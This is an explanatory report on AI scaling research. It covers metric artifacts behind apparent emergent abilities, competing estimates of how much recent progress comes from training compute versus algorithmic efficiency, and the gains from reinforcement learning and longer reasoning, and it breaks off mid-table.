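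Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers create many of these jumps through their choice of metric. Suppose an answer is several tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^k, where k is the number of tokens. Steady progress on single tokens then looks like a sudden jump on long answers:

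| Chance of getting each token right | 5-token answer | 10-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the pattern fits what they found in GPT-3 models. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy jumped with scale when they required the exact answer. When they counted how many tokens were wrong in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. They also gave the models many more test questions, and even the smallest model scored above chance. The earlier tests had too few questions to distinguish a very low score from zero.

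"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported cases of emergent abilities. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two metrics. One requires an exact match with the answer, and the other gives full credit if the model rates the correct option highest and none otherwise.

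Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell with scale while scores stayed near chance. But they considered all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose between options, so errors could not compound over a long answer.

When Du and colleagues tested this kind of task using MMLU, their models' accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can change smoothly. The Brier score, which measures error in the probabilities, fell before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score of a model that gives all four options equal probability. This early improvement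 came from the models learning to guess more evenly, before they learned to answer the questions.

The same threshold of about 2.2 appeared on a Chinese exam benchmark and on math word problems in both languages, while scores on the other eight sets of tasks improved from the start. Even on the tasks with a threshold, scores rose gradually once they were above chance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that some abilities begin at a point that can't be predicted from earlier scores, but gives less support to the claim that they appear suddenly.

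Chance differences between training runs may account for some of the sharpness. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to add numbers in runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous metric. If larger models are more likely to land in the better cluster, a researcher who trains one model of each size could see a sudden jump even if that likelihood rises gradually.

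Other researchers have found abrupt changes within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output shifted at the same point in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. However, a sharp change during one run differs from a jump between small and large models, so these findings are only indirect evidence of what the next increase in compute will do.

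The metric argument explains the sudden jumps on exact-answer tasks well, and forecasters can apply it by measuring partial progress with enough questions to detect it. It works less well for MMLU and similar tests, where partial progress was invisible until the threshold. *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a reply to Schaeffer and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, adds the practical objection that a straight line on a graph of loss is of little help to someone who doesn't know at what loss a model can reorganise a codebase on its own.

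Jumps that come from strict scoring can also matter to the people who use a model. A program that crashes on its last line may be little more useful than one that crashes on its first. If any error ruins a 100-step job, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes about 5% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%.

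## How much recent progress do public data attribute to compute?

Public data suggest that training compute accounts for roughly half of recent AI progress, if the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year. Estimates vary widely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80–90% of the performance of the best models up to early 2025 to compute, but it probably overestimates how much compute some of those models used. Compute's share could be below 20% for periods when developers improved their models without making training runs much larger.

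Outside researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They collect scores, release dates and compute estimates for many models, estimate how much improvement the extra compute should have produced, and attribute the rest to better algorithms and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs doesn't explain. If researchers overestimate the effect of compute, they underestimate algorithmic progress, and vice versa.

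Three other studies estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied pretraining loss up to 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues used the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI, 2025) measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls in newer models.

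| Study | Models | Measure of capability | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231, from 2012–2023 | Loss on encyclopedia and news text | Efficiency grew about 3-fold a year | Covers only pretraining |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 179, from 2023–2025 | Combined score from 38 benchmarks | Efficiency grew about 6-fold a year | Effect of compute comes from 12 models |
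| Mertens and colleagues | 809, from late 2022 to March 2025 | MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | Compute explains 80–90% of the top scores | Doubtful compute figures for the top models |
| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | Efficiency grew 16- to 60-fold a year when catching up | A few models determine each trend |

### Why compute and time are hard to separate

Developers used more compute and better methods at the same time. Suppose the best score on some index rises 10 points a year while training compute grows fivefold a year. Better methods added 2 points if the extra compute added 8, but 7 points if it added only 3. When every later model also uses more compute, both explanations fit the data equally well.

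The same problem appears in a simple formula:

score = k × log(compute) + g × time

Here k is the score gain per unit of log(compute), and g is the yearly score gain from better methods. If log(compute) grows by r a year, the score grows by kr + g a year. We can then estimate the total from the data, but not how much of it comes from compute and how much from better methods.

To separate the effect of compute from other changes over time, researchers need models from the same period with different amounts of compute, or models from different periods with similar amounts. Such models exist, but they often differ in other ways. The smaller ones may come from less experienced developers or have been trained on a larger model's outputs.

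Developers also choose how much compute and data to use, and the choice may depend on how good their methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can distort the estimates in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, a statistical model will attribute part of their advantage to the data and underestimate algorithmic progress. If developers with weaker methods use more data to compensate, the data will seem less useful than it is, and the model will overestimate algorithmic progress.

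Whitfill simulated both cases with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of a developer's methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The figures depend on how much developers differ, but the simulation shows that estimates from even a large dataset can be badly wrong. Experiments avoid the problem because researchers can change the compute while keeping the methods fixed.

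### The estimate for 2012–2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula and let its penalties for limited model size and limited data shrink over time:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference date, both in years. The constants a and b measure how fast better methods reduce the two penalties. Dividing b by β gives the growth rate of data efficiency, and dividing a by α gives the growth rate of parameter efficiency. Their sum is the growth rate of compute efficiency.

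By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold gain a year, which later work usually rounds to threefold. Extrapolated over 2014–2023, the gains from better methods were equivalent to about 22,000 times as much compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, actual compute accounted for 58% of the growth in effective compute.

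Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also compared pairs of models using a Shapley decomposition, a way to divide a result among several factors. It averages what each factor adds over every possible order of adding them. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation in scores, release date alone explains 30%, and both together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 30 points. The date's share is 20. The method divides the overlap evenly, so it gives a definite answer even when the data can't show which factor was responsible.

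This decomposition attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets. Their share was 81% from a simple 2012 network to GPT-3, and 93% from an early 2018 transformer to GPT-3. (The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models.) Compute's share was higher for the later pair because developers scaled up quickly after 2018.

The threefold figure is now mainly of historical interest. It leaves out reinforcement learning and other improvements after pretraining, and no pair of models in the data showed a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold. Whitfill's criticism is more serious: the data exponent β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Because the growth rate is b divided by β, a β that is nine times too small makes the estimated growth rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to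 the whole threefold gain, efficiency would have grown only about 13% a year.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, still called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. A later calculation with updated data widened the 95% interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

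### How the Rosetta Stone study isolates compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to separate the effect of compute from that of time by comparing models only within the same family. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes. Models in a family share the same methods and data, so differences in their capability should mostly reflect compute.

They assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, and the quality of its methods, b:

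C = k × ln(F) + b

Within a family, b is constant, so the slope of capability against ln(F) is k. It averaged 0.168 across the three families. With k fixed, the researchers could calculate b for any other model by subtracting k × ln(F) from its capability. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year among non-distilled models at the capability frontier.

To keep capability constant while b rises by 0.297, k × ln(F) has to fall by 0.297. Compute therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

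The answer is very sensitive to k, as the separate estimates for each Llama family show:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

Compute seems to have helped less in the Llama 3.1 family, so estimates based on that family attribute more of the industry's progress to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of this result but had no strong reason to exclude it. It is also unclear whether a slope estimated from one company's open models applies to OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models.

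Other ways of analysing the same scores gave different estimates. Estimating k from all models with known compute lowered the estimated efficiency gain at the capability frontier to 2.7-fold a year. This estimate is probably biased downwards, because models with more compute also tend to use better methods, so k includes some of the benefit of those methods. A regression on both compute and release date gave 20-fold, but the two rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Directly comparing models with similar capability gave a median of about 10-fold, with individual estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold.

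The central estimate also implies that about 46% of the frontier's gain came from compute. On the study's scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, the frontier rose 0.55 points a year. Better methods would have raised it by about 0.30 points a year without any extra compute, which leaves 0.25 points for compute.

### Where the 80–90% figure comes from

Mertens and colleagues used far more models, most of them open-weight, and added a factor that the other studies ignored: some developers get better results than others from the same compute. They fitted this equation to MMLU-Pro scores, adjusted for guessing:

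log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which moves a model from 50% to 69%. The period effect measures shared progress between three periods, the developer effect measures a company's own methods, and the model effect is what remains.

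Shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last of the three periods. Their midpoints are about 1.6 years apart, which makes the gain about 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate. However, all of the gain came between the first and second periods. Among major developers alone, the gain was about 2.2-fold and not statistically significant.

The study's Shapley decomposition attributes much less than 80–90% to compute. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, developers' own methods explain 14%, and nearly half remains unexplained. Among major developers, compute explains 45%. Within the same developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after adjusting for the release period.

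The 80–90% figure comes from dividing up the scores of two models. Compute accounts for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Unlike a share of an improvement, a share of a score depends on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point. The published percentages are consistent with a starting point of about 10^18 FLOP. A starting point of 10^21 FLOP would give about 62% and 84%.

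The change between the two models is easier to interpret. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and Mertens and colleagues divided the rise as follows:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Model effects | −1.3 |
| Total (parts don't add up exactly because of rounding) | +2.5 |

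Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. The negative model effect means GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute, date and developer would predict. OpenAI may have used compute inefficiently, or GPT-4.5 may have used less compute than the study assumes.

The second explanation is very likely at least partly right. Mertens and colleagues took their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP (10^27.6), from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes unofficial estimates. At the top of Epoch AI's ranges, the training run used 100,000 H100 chips for 165 days. Even at their full theoretical speed in the usual 16-bit format, those chips would perform only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that a run of just 10^27 FLOP would require at least 200,000 chips.

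If GPT-4.5 instead used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, near the middle of the range implied by Epoch AI's hardware estimates, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 1.9, or about 75% of the improvement (65% and 92% at the ends of the range). Compute would still be the largest factor, but better methods would no longer seem negligible.

This calculation uses the slope of 0.79, which may be too steep at the frontier. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47. With that slope and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, compute explains about 44% of the improvement. But overestimating the largest models' compute would flatten the slope, so 44% is probably too low.

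Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect figures and still found compute to be the main factor. The top model in that analysis was DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2% and a listed compute of 10^25.8 FLOP. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The listed figure overstates the compute about 18-fold and matches what the rule gives if all 671 billion parameters are counted.

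With the lower figure, compute explains only about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek is known for efficient training, so this comparison probably understates compute's importance elsewhere. The published breakdown also contains an arithmetic error. Its parts add up to 1.2 and its stated total is 2.5, but the actual change in log-odds is 1.8.

### Why smaller models give a different answer

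Below the frontier, Mertens and colleagues found that better methods matter much more. The compute needed for a major developer's model to score at least 15% fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to this reduction. The reduction was nearly 8,000-fold when the analysis included smaller developers.

This result differs because it comes from a different comparison. A developer that wants the highest possible score combines good methods with the largest run it can afford, so both contribute to the gain. When researchers instead hold the score fixed and look for the cheapest model that reaches it, any saving has to come from better methods, better data or help from another model, not from extra compute.

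Some of these savings look larger than they are because developers used other models to build the efficient ones. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result on the larger model's outputs, but Minitron's compute figure excludes the larger model's training. Microsoft's estimated efficiency is also among the highest, about 60 times that of small developers, but its Phi models learned from synthetic data generated by larger models. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimated advantage over small developers is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

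### What a sample ending with GPT-4.5 misses

The study's data end a month after the release of GPT-4.5, an unusually large pretraining run. The study also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. When those models were included, compute became less important at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Yet it scored 0.56 points higher on the scale used by Ho, Denain and colleagues, a bigger gain than the 0.49 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If the data had run a few months longer and ended with GPT-5, compute would have explained none of the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

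The 80–90% figure therefore describes the period when developers improved their best models mainly by making them larger. It is weak evidence about later progress, which came increasingly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

### How fast do other models catch up?

In an analysis for MIRI, Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several levels on the index, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a trend line to them. The median trend was a 16-fold fall in compute per year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he considered more reliable was about 60-fold per year.

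Two of Alibaba's Qwen models show how this can happen. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At a constant rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year.

The trends ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year between levels because only a few models determined each one. One critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result, since their developers had apparently used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. A trend line through the two implies extremely fast progress, but the difference in compute mostly reflects how differently the two companies trained their models.

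Scher repeated the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The weighted average fell from 60-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the objection explains some of the first estimate and little of the second. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a more extreme example of the same problem. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that gain repeated every month for a year, it would compound to 244-million-fold.

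Catching up is also easier than making the first advance, because later developers know the capability is possible and can train on the outputs of models that already have it. DistilBERT, an early model trained on the outputs of the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Newer models may also do more reasoning when they answer, or have more training on the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks. The 16- to 60-fold range is useful for estimating how soon models trained with less compute will match today's best, but it probably overstates the contribution of better methods at the frontier.

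### Calculating compute's share

The logarithmic method for dividing up effective compute also gives compute's share of yearly growth:

compute's share = ln(compute growth) / [ln(compute growth) + ln(efficiency growth)]

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the logarithms are 1.50 and 1.10. Compute's share is 1.50/2.60, or 58%. The table shows how the share changes with other assumptions:

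| Yearly growth in compute | Efficiency grows 3-fold | Efficiency grows 6-fold | Efficiency grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 58% | 46% | 40% |
| 1.5-fold | 27% | 18% | 15% |

The choice of efficiency study can determine whether compute or algorithms appear to account for more of the progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses fourfold growth in compute and sixfold growth in efficiency, which gives compute a 44% share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts compute growth at fivefold and cites a 2024 study for efficiency. With a threefold gain in efficiency, fivefold compute growth would give compute a 59% share.

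Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year (*The Closing Window*, 2026). In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it accounts for 68% of progress at the low end of that interval and 28% at the high end. This uncertainty also affects forecasts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without any growth in compute or human researchers. In his model, knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

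The lower row of the table matters because most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which implies growth of at most about 1.55-fold a year. If efficiency grew sixfold a year over that period, compute explains only about 18% of the growth in effective compute.

Even 18% may be too high, because if compute grew more slowly than researchers assumed, better methods must have contributed more to produce the same capabilities. In the Rosetta Stone study, the frontier rose 0.55 points a year and k was 0.168. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, it would have added only about 0.07 points a year, or 12% of the gain. Efficiency would then have had to grow about 18-fold a year to account for the rest.

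All these shares also credit algorithms with any gains that appear only in large runs, which developers could not have achieved without more compute.

Outsiders' compute estimates are least reliable for the most important models. For example, Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly from their benchmark scores, so those estimates can't be used to explain the scores. Developers know how much compute their own models used and can run controlled comparisons, so their internal data is valuable even though outsiders can rarely check it.

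## What did reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add?

OpenAI and Anthropic made their models much more capable from GPT-4o to o3 and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in pretraining loss. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning (RL) and the longer reasoning that RL made useful. The first reasoning models needed little extra training compute but used far more compute for each answer. RL's share of training compute has since grown, and researchers disagree about how much more capability it can add.

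### How RL trains a model to reason

Maths problems suit RL because a program can check the answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a typical procedure on a model with 8 billion parameters:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at the same problem. Each contains up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning, followed by a solution of up to 2,048 tokens.
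2. A checker scores each final answer.
3. The training program subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts from each attempt's own score. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0 and four attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Right attempts then get +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
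5. The updated model moves on to other problems, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

Some developers first train the model on examples of written-out reasoning, but the score in RL depends only on the final answer. If the model is right more often when it works in small steps, checks a result or abandons a failing approach, RL makes those habits more common. Reasoning also tends to get longer. Khatri and colleagues had to cut off very long attempts by inserting a message that time was up, because runaway length makes training unstable.

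The model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 of its attempts are right or all are wrong, because no attempt then scores differently from the average. Khatri and colleagues ignored such problems and permanently removed any that the model solved at least 90% of the time. As a model improves, it therefore needs harder problems to keep learning.

### How longer reasoning improves answers

A model that must answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of arithmetic first. Each reasoning token adds arithmetic, and because the model reads its earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, it can build on intermediate results. Generating ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times as much inference compute.

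In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have matched the gain from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. They fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then found where it reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1. A similar comparison of Claude models gave a central estimate of about ten times, with a range of 1 to 100 times. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

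Ho and Berg compared the effects of training and longer reasoning using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". Each accounted for roughly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This probably overstates training's share slightly, because even without extended thinking the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking increased its output by another factor of 10 to 20.

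The benefit also depended on the task. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed almost no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning helped greatly with competition maths and very little with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. Developers can check maths answers automatically and have worked hard on improving maths performance, so the average gains may overstate the benefit for work that is harder to grade.

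### Capability rose while pretraining loss stayed flat

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who proposed pretraining loss as an industry standard, acknowledges that it misses progress made after pretraining, as Mint's *Explained* reports. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, showed how large the omission is. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The figures below come from two Chinese news reports, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and an article by IT之家:

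| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses are comparable only within each company. OpenAI's score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

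GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, so better pretraining still helped, but reasoning training produced a larger gain with much less training compute. The three Sonnet models have equal losses, which suggests that Anthropic built them on the same pretrained model, as Ho and Berg had assumed. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, an informal name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5, gained almost three points before Anthropic introduced extended thinking, so other kinds of post-training helped too.

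Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in public ones, which could distort comparisons between the companies. Comparisons within each company are less affected, and Epoch AI's public index ranks the OpenAI models in the same order, with o3 at 146.8, o1 at 142.3 and GPT-4.5 at 137.2.

A given fall in loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability. 机器之心 reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before, without a comparable acceleration in the ECI.

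### The acceleration of 2024

The best score on the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, joined at a break, to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit.

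A broken line will always fit at least as well as a single straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The broken line scored better on both, with evidence ratios of 13.5 and 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the broken line scored better in 90% of the samples on the first criterion and about 80% on the second. The 90% intervals are 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The main limitation is that Epoch AI didn't test a smooth exponential curve, which might fit as well as a sudden break.

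OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, after that interval ended, but they could still be the main cause. The fit's two lines had to meet, so it couldn't include a sudden jump, and a jump in September would have moved the estimated break earlier.

A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for jumps. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each of four datasets and tested how well each curve predicted the following six months. The datasets were the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of maths benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On all but the WeirdML index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the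 exact growth rate remains uncertain.

Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. This may be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not emphasised in RL. There may also be too little data to show an acceleration, since scores go back only about a year before the first reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, so they are weak evidence of an equal speed-up in other kinds of work.

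### Does this count as compute scaling?

Studies that divide progress between training compute and algorithms attribute nearly all of the initial gain from reasoning training to algorithms. If reasoning training improves a model as much as ten times the training compute would, but adds only 20% to training compute, then compute accounts for log 1.2 / log 10, or about 8%, of the gain. But this calculation leaves out inference compute. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 20 to 60 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning training was an algorithmic advance, and part of its benefit came from letting users get better answers by using more inference compute.

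Later gains depended more on training compute. RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. RL started with so little compute that even a tenfold increase could have little effect on total training compute. A study that counts only that total would therefore attribute much of the gain from this scaling to algorithms.

### How performance grows with RL compute

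Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the share of problems a model solves depends on RL compute. They fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, the model makes 50% of that gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute and 94% at four times, with each further doubling adding less.

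Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer reasoning slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling.

A larger model had a much higher performance ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute. This fits Pachocki's view, given in the essay where OpenAI published its losses, that RL draws out abilities latent in the pretrained model. If he is right, pretraining and RL strengthen each other, and a developer whose model no longer improves with more RL could make further progress by starting from a better pretrained model.

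The ceiling in these experiments applies to one model and one set of about 53,000 maths problems, and extra compute meant going over the same problems again, so it isn't a general limit on RL. The shape of the curve is also a poor guide to results at much higher compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares it with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, and finds that both fit the observed data almost perfectly. The flattening appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets. Predictions in maths were reliable up to about twice the compute in the observed data, and those in coding and planning were less reliable. OpenAI increased RL compute by much more than that between o1 and o3.

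### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that developers have nearly run out of improvements they can get from RL with little compute. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he describes their shift from scaling up pretraining to scaling up RL. Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, while RL on a maths problem may give it only one score after thousands of tokens, so the model learns much less from each unit of compute during RL.

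Ord used charts that OpenAI published for o1 to estimate the returns to inference compute and RL compute. With 100 times the inference compute, scores on AIME, a competition maths exam, rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the RL compute, they rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. In a later chart covering o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised scores on a version of the exam from about 26% to 88%, which is consistent with that estimate. Ord combined these figures with estimates of how inference compute substitutes for pretraining, and concluded that matching the gain from one whole-number generation of GPT would take about a million times the RL compute.

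These estimates are rough. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, and the main comparison relies on one type of maths exam and one company's models. The million-fold figure also assumes that the exchange rates between RL, inference and pretraining stay constant over huge ranges. But Khatri and colleagues also found diminishing returns on a fixed set of tasks.

Ord's second concern is that a developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for long reasoning every time the model answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that harder tasks often take more steps, but argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fast. If so, mainly the newest abilities would be expensive to use.

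Ryan Greenblatt makes a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model uses more tokens on a week-long project than on a ten-minute job, just as a person uses more hours. If the model's cost rises only in proportion to the human's, AI has not become less competitive. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, although some advances, probably including gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, relied on much more inference compute relative to human cost. In a related analysis, Redwood Research divided the cost of models' tokens by the cost of human labour on METR's tasks and concluded that Ord's method significantly overestimates what models cost per hour.

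The replies weaken the claim that longer reasoning makes AI steadily less affordable, but they do less to answer Ord's claim about the returns to RL training.

### A one-time gain or a continuing trend?

A one-time gain would raise capability but leave the later growth rate unchanged. OpenAI's models show a large jump followed by slower but continuing progress. On the version of the ECI that Epoch AI used to test for the acceleration, the score rose 14 points in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1, then another 10 points in the year between o1 and GPT-5.2, while pretraining loss was nearly flat. That later pace is still faster than the six points a year gained by the best non-reasoning models.

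That progress could slow as RL compute catches up with pretraining compute. The table shows what happens if a developer repeatedly increases RL compute tenfold while pretraining compute stays at 1:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
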